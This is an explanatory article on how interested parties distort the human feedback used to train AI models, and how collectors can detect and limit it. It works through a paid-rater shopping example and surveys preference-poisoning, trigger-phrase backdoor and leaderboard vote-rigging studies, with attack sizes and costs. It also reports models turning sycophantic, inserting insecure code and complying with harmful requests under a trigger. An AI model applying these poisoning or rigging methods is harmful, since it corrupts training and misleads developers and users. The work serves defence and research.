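# Detecting and correcting manipulated feedback in training data from interested parties

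## What manipulated feedback is and how it reaches a model

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of their output. A user taps a thumbs-up, a contractor picks the better of two answers, or a reader marks a message as spam, and training adjusts the model towards what those people approved. Any such label, rating, vote, comparison or report is a feedback signal, and the person, organisation or AI system that provides it is a supplier. Most suppliers have no stake in what the model learns, but some do. A seller wants a shopping assistant to recommend its brand, and a spammer wants a filter to let his messages through. An interested party is anyone who gains if the model learns something false or one-sided, and who either is a supplier or pays or controls one.

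Feedback is manipulated when it differs from the supplier's honest judgement because the difference serves an interest. Mistakes do not count, and neither do sincere opinions that happen to please a seller. Detecting and correcting manipulated feedback is difficult mostly because the definition depends on motive, and a dataset contains only the labels.

### From a rating to a model's behaviour

The simplest feedback is a reaction to a single answer, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A class label puts an item in a category, such as spam or not spam, and a classifier learns to reproduce these labels. For assistants that write free text, developers have relied on preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The usual reason, given by Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is that people cannot put a meaningful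 number on a paragraph but can reliably tell which of two paragraphs they prefer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way of using human comparisons of answers to shape a model's behaviour. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, which the language model GPT-3 was trained to imitate. They then ranked the model's outputs on a larger set of prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much the contractors would like that answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,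 or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

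Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Inverting the formula converts a win rate w into a reward gap of ln(w / (1 − w)). Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). In this basic form, every recorded choice has the same weight in that average, regardless of who made it or why.

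Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. When developers train a language model to maximize reward, they subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the model they started with. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the exact solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β), so a smaller β magnifies the effect of any difference in reward.

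Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, until its probabilities relative to the starting model fit the recorded comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from individual answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs.

Reactions from ordinary users can reach a model in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the few people who leave them have a great deal of influence. The team trained a classifier on a million examples to predict hearts, then rewarded a Llama model for high predictions, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested two weightings of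 the heart reward on live users. The heavier one raised the rate of hearts by 28% and the lighter one by 9.7%. The model's tone turned bubbly, and over-optimisation produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", yet they kept adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to limit the harm.

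Honest feedback can also distort a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The model began to flatter people and to validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its explanation is that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and that the combined changes weakened the reward signal that had held flattery in check. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar bias in a production chat system. Users tend to give the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up data learns to score pleasantries highly. The developers used that model to rank candidate answers but not directly as a training reward. A change in behaviour after new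 feedback is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

### Four sources of wrong or unusual labels

Random error is the most ordinary source of inaccurate feedback. People misread, press the wrong button or guess when the options are close. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on human preferences, notes significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to rate consistently.

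Carelessness is different because the supplier is hardly judging at all. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer labels every item but provides no information about any of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt that carelessness causes most bad labels. They compared the scores the same person gave to two very similar items, and found a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 such pairs in one dataset and 36% of 673 in another. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of it to raters who had no opinion to report or who made one up on the spot.

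Honest disagreement comes from people who paid attention and see the matter differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. A collector who discards every label that departs from the majority will therefore mostly discard sincere opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that spam filters distort the distribution of labels they are meant to clean, and that research on honest variation has rarely engaged with label quality.

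Manipulation can look like any of these. It differs in its motive and sometimes in its pattern, since the supplier can distort only the items whose labels affect what the interested party gains and label everything else carefully. Nobody has to be paid for this to happen. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 when honest reporting would produce an average of 5. By reporting a score below 3, he lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the result he wants. He sincerely dislikes the answer, but the score he enters is not his honest judgement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as the normal condition of feedback collection, because annotators become strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined. That seems too strong for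 contractors who will never see the finished model and do not care about it, but it fairly describes anyone with a product to sell.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, for one published method of learning from diverse raters, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case destroy nearly all the value of the trained model. The proof shows that one dishonest labeler among many is not necessarily harmless, though it does not show how likely such damage is.

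### A shopping assistant with 25 paid raters

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a shopping assistant on preference comparisons. It has 20,000 pairs of answers and 500 raters who each judge 200 pairs, so every pair receives 5 judgements, for a total of 100,000. In 1,000 of the pairs, only one answer recommends brand X. The two answers are equally good, and honest raters choose the X answer half the time. X's seller secretly pays 25 of the raters. Each rater judges 10 of the X pairs, and the paid raters always choose the X answer.

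The X pairs collect 5,000 judgements. The 475 honest raters supply 4,750 of them and pick X in 2,375; the paid raters supply 250 and pick X in all 250. The measured win rate is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525

or 52.5%, which Bradley-Terry converts into a reward gap of ln(0.525/0.475), about 0.10. The true gap is zero.

About half of the 250 paid choices would have gone to X anyway, so the seller's payments altered only about 125 judgements. The contamination rate, the share of feedback that is manipulated, is 2.5% on the X pairs and 0.125% across the whole dataset. A random audit of 200 judgements would most likely find none of the altered ones. The paid raters are as good as anyone on their other 190 comparisons.

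The effect of a 0.10 gap depends on β. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a default for KTO, where β plays a similar role to the one it has in DPO. With β at 0.1, the odds of the X answer in the exact solution above rise by a factor of exp(0.10/0.1), about 2.7, so an assistant that initially chose X in half of these cases would end up choosing it in 73%. With β at 0.5, it would choose X in 55%. These numbers show only how the mechanism scales, because real training runs stop short of the exact solution, and a reward model that generalises across prompts may shrink the gap or extend it to questions no paid rater saw.

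Combining several annotators' judgements into one label is common, and it makes the problem worse. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or collapse several judgements into a single consensus label. If the company replaces the 5 judgements on each pair with their majority, X wins about 54.7% of the pairs and the learned gap nearly doubles, to 0.19. Majority voting amplifies any lean in the individual votes, which here comes only from the seller's payments.

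### Why more data cures one problem and not the other

Suppose instead that nobody is paid and every rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The X pairs still come out at 50% on average, because slips towards X and slips away from it are equally common. On a pair where 70% of people truly prefer A, the measured share drops to 66%. Symmetric slips therefore shrink real gaps but do not create false ones or reverse a ranking. Chance also shifts the measured share, but by less as the number of judgements grows. With 500 judgements on X pairs, a true 50% will typically be off by a little over 2 percentage points. With 5,000 the typical error is 0.7 points, and with 50,000 it is 0.2.

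Collecting more judgements does not remove the 2.5 points that the paid raters add. As long as the seller pays 5% of raters, the measured rate settles at 52.5%. The shift is hard to distinguish from chance at 500 judgements, but at 50,000 it is more than ten times the typical fluctuation. Any statistical test would then show a firm preference for X, so the extra data makes the company more certain of a false conclusion.

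Dilution is the exception. If the company recruits 5,000 raters and the seller can still afford only 25, the win rate falls to 50.25% and the gap to 0.01. This works only if the seller's effort stays fixed while the pool grows, which depends on the seller's budget and the company's recruiting.

Carelessness and missing opinions fall somewhere between these cases. In one of their datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent ones, and that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Because such errors lean in one direction, they will not cancel out. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores may be arithmetic, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also leaves open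 whether filtering out such raters would improve a trained model. Still, bias in the data does not by itself imply that anyone introduced it deliberately.

### What the labels cannot settle

The shopping company's complete table of judgements could have arisen without anyone being paid. Twenty-five of the raters might simply love brand X and have chosen it every time in good faith. Or the 25 might be experts who noticed that X really is the better product, while the other 475 were guessing. The table would be identical in every case, so no calculation on the labels alone can tell these explanations apart. The labels show who sides with whom, but not which side is right. The same ambiguity appears in the algebra of statistical models of rater reliability.

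Every method of detection or correction therefore uses something from outside the labels. One option is a trusted set, a small body of labels from people with no stake in the result. A related option is to question annotators a second time, as in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label, then later judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. In one item, only one annotator had chosen a particular label, and both that annotator and the others rejected it on review, so it counted as an error. Labels that survived review counted as honest variation. The first round took each annotator about 26 hours for 500 items, and the second about 15. The method suits honest mistakes, but a rater paid by an interested party would vouch for his own label.

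The company can also use what it knows about incentives. If it knows which answers X's seller profits from, it can check whether some raters favor X only in those answers. This would not distinguish a paid rater from an enthusiast, but it narrows the search to a few raters and items.

The simplest option is to assume that the majority is right, and many methods do so implicitly. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict each other about a pair, KTO's default update favours the answer most of them preferred, whereas DPO can end up favouring the minority's answer. They count this as an advantage of KTO, and for ordinary noise it is. In the shopping data, though, 95% of the raters are honest and the majority on the X pairs is still wrong, because the honest raters split evenly and the 25 paid raters decide the result. The assumption is weakest on close questions like these,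 where a few dishonest votes can change the majority.

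## Who gains from distorting feedback, and how much of it they need

The people responsible for a dataset cannot tell a paid rater from an enthusiast by labels alone, so their search for manipulated feedback starts with motives. Before looking at any ratings, they can list everyone who supplies the data and anyone who might pay those suppliers, and ask what each would gain if the model learned something false. That gain usually depends on a small part of the data, the items at stake. For X's seller, these are the 1,000 pairs in which only one answer recommends X.

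### A table of interests

The table below shows what the list might look like for the shopping assistant. A narrow change alters the model's behaviour on a few subjects, and a general change alters it on almost all of them.

| Supplier, or whoever pays one | What they gain | Items at stake | Change they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Usually nothing; a scammer gets his own listings or messages past a filter | Items that resemble what the scammer sends | Narrow |
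| Paid annotators | More pay per hour, and an account that stays open | Every item, especially slow and difficult ones | None; the damage is general |
| Labelling contractors | Payment for volume and a renewed contract | Every item, especially those the client inspects | None; they want the data to look good |
| Sellers | Recommendations for their products | Answers that mention their products or product category | Narrow |
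| Sellers' competitors | Fewer recommendations for a rival | Answers that mention the rival | Narrow |
| Rival AI developers | A worse competing assistant | Potentially every item | General |
| Political groups | Kinder treatment of a cause, or harsher treatment of an opponent | Answers about contested subjects, people and organisations | Narrow, though the subject may be broad |

The rows overlap, since a seller may act through annotators or open his own user accounts. Other datasets need other rows, including one for developers, who have a stake in public leaderboards where users vote between models, and one for any AI system that supplies feedback. Coding assistants learn from whether programmers accept or correct their suggestions. For these, *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) names competitors who want to degrade the model and attackers who want it to write code they can later exploit.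 In the paper's experiments on a rebuilt code-completion system, a small number of crafted samples also made the model insert advertisements.

The differences in the last column affect what the company can expect to notice. A rival who made the assistant worse at everything would probably lower its scores on routine tests, but a seller who made it recommend one brand slightly more often would not change those scores.

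### Annotators who cheat for pay

The documented fraud among annotation workers is mostly motivated by pay. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents from the labelling company Scale AI. The documents concern a project, running between March 2023 and April 2024, in which supposed experts produced training data for Google. According to the documents, contributors flooded the project with spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some the company caught came back using a VPN to hide their location. One former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single batch. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer,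 so it remains unclear how much spam reached Google's models.

A second investigation, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, examined who uses annotators' accounts. Reporters for the non-profit, which investigates automated systems, posed as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and on similar services. Pay depends on the country of the account, so workers in Kenya or India rent American and European identities and split the wages with the owners. One worker said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half the wages. A man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The traders' claims deserve some scepticism, because one of them took $100 from a reporter and never delivered an account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and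 monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

Neither report describes a worker paid to favour a product or a cause. A worker who submits gibberish is careless rather than an interested party. The account market matters because, if a contractor cannot tell who is using an account, a product's seller could rent 25 accounts and appear in the data as 25 unrelated people.

He would also need to find the right project, which may be easier than clients assume. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale AI managed work for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files.

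### Spammers and the Gmail filter

Spam filtering provides better field evidence of people trying to change what a model learns. Gmail's filter learns partly from users, who can report a message as spam or move one out of the spam folder. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written from inside Google, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported large quantities of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted the filter to move its boundary just far enough to let messages like their own through.

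Bursztein calls this model skewing, and he distinguishes it from feedback weaponization, in which people use ratings or abuse reports to get legitimate content punished. As an example of weaponization, he describes how a group on the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push the CNN app down in the app stores. He also reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take down a competitor.

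The distinction changes where a collector should look for the culprit. In skewing, the culprit is usually the person whose content benefits, whereas weaponization involves feedback on the victim's items, and the beneficiary may not appear in the data. If the shopping assistant turned against brand Y, the company would have to look for the culprit among Y's competitors.

The party that obviously benefits from manipulated feedback may not be responsible for it. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content, either to hide their own content among it or to trick Google into penalising its owner. A sudden run of suspicious ratings in favour of brand X is therefore a reason to investigate the raters, but only weak evidence that X's seller was behind them.

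The Gmail account is limited evidence about danger because it comes from the defender and omits both the number of false reports and how far the filter shifted. It does show that organised groups considered the method worth repeating.

### Experiments on how much is enough

Researchers have measured how much manipulated feedback is needed by planting it in their own training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an aim very like the seller's, which was to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They note that marketing teams have a strong incentive to do the same. They added 3,500 preference pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (roughly 1%) and 2,000 pairs to one of 44,000 (roughly 5%).

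With the smaller dataset, a reward model trained on clean data preferred the planted favourable answers 31% of the time over the answers people originally chose. After the manipulation, this rose to 95%. The model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so the usual test of a reward model would not have detected the manipulation.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward models to train an 11-billion-parameter language model over three rounds. They counted an attempt as successful if the intended mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was easier to train into the model than criticism. The model included the name in at least 95% of its answers in ten of the twelve favourable cases, but in 3% or fewer in five of the unfavourable cases.

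The most dramatic of these results describe a clumsy attack, because a company would quickly notice an assistant that praised Coca Cola in nearly every answer. The experiment also gave the attacker more power than a paid rater has. The attacker wrote the planted answers as well as the labels, and the language model learned to imitate those answers before the reward model scored anything. A seller would have similar power if it contributed to a public dataset that a developer then downloaded.

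Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can prompt the model and rate its replies but cannot write them. Most of their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were manipulated. One set of manipulated ratings promoted a false claim about an invented animal. The model picked the claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had phrased the prompts. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

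The team used false financial news to test different amounts of manipulated and clean feedback. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, since small models guess at such questions. After training on 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time. The manipulation's success depended mainly on the number of manipulated ratings and only slightly on the amount of clean feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the manipulated ratings all favor the same change in the model, while the clean ratings concern other matters and do little to counteract them.

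Multiple-choice questions overstate the effect a user would see. When the team asked open-ended questions, the model mostly ignored the planted facts. Even with 5,000 manipulated ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of answers contained false content. Insecure code was easier to induce. After 200 manipulated ratings out of 2,000, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to install a fact that contradicts what it knows. If they are right, the shopping company is at greater risk than the results on invented animals would suggest, because the assistant can already recommend X and the seller only needs to make it do so more often.

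With DPO in place of KTO, the model gave the false claim about the animal in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, compared with 51% and 65% under KTO. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable, which seems to overstate their similarity. When they let the attacker place the same number of examples directly in the training data, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open answers. The ordinary user was therefore limited mainly by his lack of control over the text, and supplying more ratings made up for little of it.

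### When extra clean data helps

The strongest evidence that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining text rather than feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

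The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 should not be applied to ratings, because it comes from demonstrations of the wanted behaviour tied to a secret phrase, and ratings are a weaker form of instruction. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually wore the effect away. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages.

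Theoretical work on preference data seems at first to point the other way. Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds preference pairs to a fixed dataset must add a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite that result and examine an attacker who instead reverses labels already in the data, which is closer to what a bribed rater does. For a simplified form of DPO, they show that reversing one label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. The gradient is the direction and strength with which the data push the model to change. This yields a minimum:

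number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g measures how strongly the honest data would push the model the attacker wants back towards the result of honest training, and 2β is the most that one reversed label can offset. If the attacker wants a model close to that result, g is small and he may need few labels. He may still fail if the labels available to him don't push the model in the right direction.

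The minimum assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and reverse any label in it. A paid rater can change only the labels on the pairs he is given, so he will often need to change more of them. Defences against deliberate attacks on fixed preference datasets are recent. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier methods for fixed datasets protected against random noise, while those designed for deliberate attacks addressed systems that collect feedback as they train.

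The two sets of results are consistent, because only honest feedback on the items at stake counteracts an interested party. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, no clean document contained the secret phrase, so adding more clean documents changed nothing. The proof by Nika and colleagues concerns an attacker who wants the model to behave in a particular way on every prompt, so more honest data can counteract him wherever that behaviour differs from what honest data would produce.

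The shopping example lies between these cases because honest raters judge the X pairs, but only 4,750 times. If n people judge two equally good answers, raising the measured win rate from 50% to w takes n × (w − 0.5) altered judgements. For 5,000 judgements and a win rate of 52.5%, that is the same 125 as before. The table shows how this number changes when the company collects more data.

| Dataset | Judgements on X pairs | Altered judgements needed for 52.5% | Share of all judgements |
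|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100,000 judgements | 5,000 | 125 | 0.125% |
| Ten times as many judgements on everything except X | 5,000 | 125 | 0.013% |
| Ten times as many judgements on X only | 50,000 | 1,250 | 0.86% |

In the second row, the contamination rate is 90% lower, but the seller's position is unchanged. Recruiting more raters to dilute the manipulated feedback, as suggested earlier, helps only to the extent that the new raters judge X pairs.

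### Planning around a narrow interest

The company should therefore estimate contamination separately for each narrow interest in its table, using only the judgements on items relevant to that interest. Subjects with the fewest judgements are the easiest to distort. Suppose brand Z appears in 10 pairs, with 50 judgements in total. Altering five of those judgements, or 0.005% of the dataset, would be enough to raise Z's win rate from 50% to 60%.

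The effect of distorted feedback depends heavily on who chooses the items each supplier sees. If the company assigns pairs at random, 25 paid raters out of 500 will handle only two or three of the 50 judgements on Z, so Z's seller cannot count on moving the result. End users choose what to rate. If X's 25 raters were users with 200 judgements each, they could make all 5,000 on pairs that include X. Combined with the 4,750 honest judgements, these would raise X's win rate to 75.6%, compared with 52.5% under random assignment. Limiting each user's contributions would reduce this advantage, unless the seller opened more accounts.

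An interested party can also try more than once. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can query the system after each update, see whether his feedback worked and adjust the next batch. If a company retrains every month, X's seller gets twelve attempts a year and can judge each one by asking the assistant what to buy.

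## Collecting feedback so that distortion is limited and leaves traces

The choices the company makes before rating begins largely determine how much influence X's seller can gain. Some limit how many judgements on X the seller's raters can supply. Others do little to stop those raters but preserve the evidence the company will need to find them.

### Who judges which pair

Random assignment probably gives the most protection for its cost. So far it has held the 25 paid raters to 250 of the 5,000 judgements on X, and the measured win rate to 52.5%. Suppose the company instead posts all its pairs in an open queue, lets raters choose, and closes each pair after five judgements. The 25 paid raters, with 200 judgements each, can take all 5,000 places on the X pairs before anyone else gets to them. The measured win rate is then 100%, for which the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite reward gap.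 (The earlier figure of 75.6% assumed that the pairs stayed open to honest raters too.)

Assigning pairs at random across all raters prevents the company from matching raters to subjects they know. It can instead assign pairs at random within a qualified group, but then the seller only needs to pay a large share of that group. If 50 of the 500 raters know enough to judge X's product category, and the 25 paid raters are among them, the paid raters supply half the judgements and the win rate rises to 75%.

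Letting raters skip pairs also gives them back some choice over which pairs they judge. Only one pair in 20 concerns X, so a paid rater who skips everything else must look at about 4,000 pairs to judge 200 about X. Honest raters sometimes need to skip, for example when they know nothing about a product, so the company should limit and record skipping rather than forbid it.

Collecting five judgements per pair instead of one does not change the average win rate on X, but it lets the company compare different raters' judgements of the same pair. Under random assignment, bribed raters form a majority on only about one of the 1,000 X pairs, so nearly every bribed judgement can be compared with several honest ones. This helps only if the company stores the five judgements separately. It also reduces coverage, since the same 100,000 judgements could have covered 100,000 pairs once each. The extra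 judgements cannot replace a back-check, because they come from the same pool of raters, some of whom the seller has bribed.

### Repeated items and known-answer items

The company can show a rater the same pair twice, some days apart, with the answers swapped. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will contradict himself every time, and someone who guesses will do so about half the time. But honest raters also contradict themselves on close pairs, while a paid rater chooses X both times. If the company dismissed the raters who were least consistent on the X pairs, it would keep all 25 paid raters and lose some honest ones. Repeats are more useful for finding which pairs are close.

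Known-answer items are a better test of carelessness. Suppose each rater's work includes 20 unmarked pairs in which one answer is plainly better, and the rater must get at least 15 of them right. A rater who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, while an honest rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance, so the company loses roughly five of its 475 honest raters. If none of the 20 items concerns X, the paid raters pass as often as the honest ones, because they have no reason to lie about anything else.

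To catch them, the company needs known-answer items in which recommending X is clearly wrong. For example, a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, and one answer recommends an X jacket that is not waterproof. With four such items per rater, someone who always chooses X gets all four wrong. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time gets three or more wrong about 0.4% of the time, so the company would lose about two honest raters by excluding everyone who does. The 24 items add 12,000 judgements, which raises the company's bill by 12%, and it would need a similar set for every other narrow interest in its table.

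A careful paid rater can still pass known-answer checks by choosing X only when the two answers are close. In this example all 1,000 X pairs are close, so a careful rater can still favour the seller in all of them. Known-answer items have to be clear-cut, so they don't test the close pairs, where dishonest judgements are hardest to recognise.

The company can also test the finished model on questions with known answers. Bursztein recommends a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must handle correctly before launch. For the shopping assistant, the set would include questions to which X is the wrong answer. This test could catch a strong bias towards X but would probably miss a slight one.

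### Hiding the brand

If the company replaces brand names with neutral labels before raters see the answers, raters who are paid to favour X, or who simply love it, may not know which answer to favour. The company then doesn't have to tell the two groups apart. But a brand's reputation and its record on repairs are legitimate reasons to prefer a product, and hiding the brand prevents raters from considering them. Hiding the name also fails if something else in the answer reveals it. For example, X's seller could tell its raters which product specifications to look for.

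### Limits, identity and records

When suppliers choose what to rate, as end users do, the company can limit how much each supplier contributes on any one brand. With a limit of 20 judgements per brand, the 25 paid raters could submit at most 500 judgements on X, and the win rate would be 54.8% instead of 75.6%. Bursztein recommends limiting the share of training data that comes from any one user or internet address, or giving each further report less weight. If a rater's second judgement on a brand counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 200 judgements would count as fewer than six.

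The seller's obvious response is to open more accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give a formula for what this costs:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of preparation

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account may take, and the brackets round up to a whole number. The seller needs 25 accounts to supply 5,000 judgements on X if each may contribute 200, and 250 accounts if each may contribute 20. Limits therefore work best when accounts are expensive. Bursztein attributes an active black market in accounts and internet addresses to the widespread use of limits.

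Verifying identity raises the cost per account. Most honest people already have a phone number or an email address, so verification is little trouble for them, though Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Verification would not catch any of the 25 paid raters, who are real people using their own accounts, or reveal who is using a rented account. Its main benefit here is that raters the company removes cannot easily come back.

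Finally, the company should record who made each judgement and when, which pair it compared, the order in which the answers appeared, how the pair reached the rater, which contractor or client was involved, and which brands each answer recommends. The company can see that 25 people chose X ten times out of ten only if it has rater identifiers. Otherwise, the data on X consist of 2,625 choices for it and 2,375 against, and no analysis could find the paid raters.

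Detailed records create a privacy risk, which the company can reduce by replacing names with codes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) analyses the public file of votes from the Chatbot Arena website, which gives a time and a coded voter identifier for each vote. These codes let an analyst group votes by voter, but they do not show whether two accounts belong to the same person.

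### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, of which it has collected millions. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Researchers also use its data to train reward models (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). Developers advertise their positions on the leaderboard, so they have a reason to interfere with it.

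Huang and colleagues found that the anonymity was weak. In their tests of 22 models, an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers from their wording with more than 95% accuracy. They also simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. Raising a model by one place within the top five took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models, which tend to have fewer votes, were easier to move. For example, 381 votes lifted one from 129th to 125th.

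Random pairing made these attacks much more laborious. The chosen model seldom appeared, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes. That is a serious obstacle if the site limits how many prompts each account may submit. Huang and colleagues estimated that the main cost of attacking a site without any defences would be $440, for building the program that recognises the model.

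In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can change the chosen model's rank even by voting on two other models, because Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together. With 20,000 rigged votes, attackers who used every pairing raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for those who rigged only the pairings that included it. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but these larger gains required thousands of votes and an attacker who always knew which models he was judging. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where he had to guess, the average gain was five places with one method and three with another.

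Collecting more honest votes makes a leaderboard harder to rig, but Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of rigged votes needed grows only roughly linearly with the size of the dataset. In their simulations on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes, adding up to 10,000 rigged votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, while gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000.

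They also describe a form of manipulation that needs no false votes. Arena assigns the models at random, but users write the prompts, so a model's supporters can ask only the kinds of question it answers best and then vote honestly. In one simulation, adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved a model from 33rd place to 18th. The shopping company can prevent this by choosing the questions as well as the raters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking, but each vote in a small group would then count for much more, so a few false votes could distort that group's results.

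### How much rigging survived the defences

Min and colleagues tested several defences in simulation. One suspended any user who cast the same vote many times in a row. Even when suspension took 100 repeats, this removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the model they were promoting was absent. An attacker who voted at random in those cases could avoid suspension.

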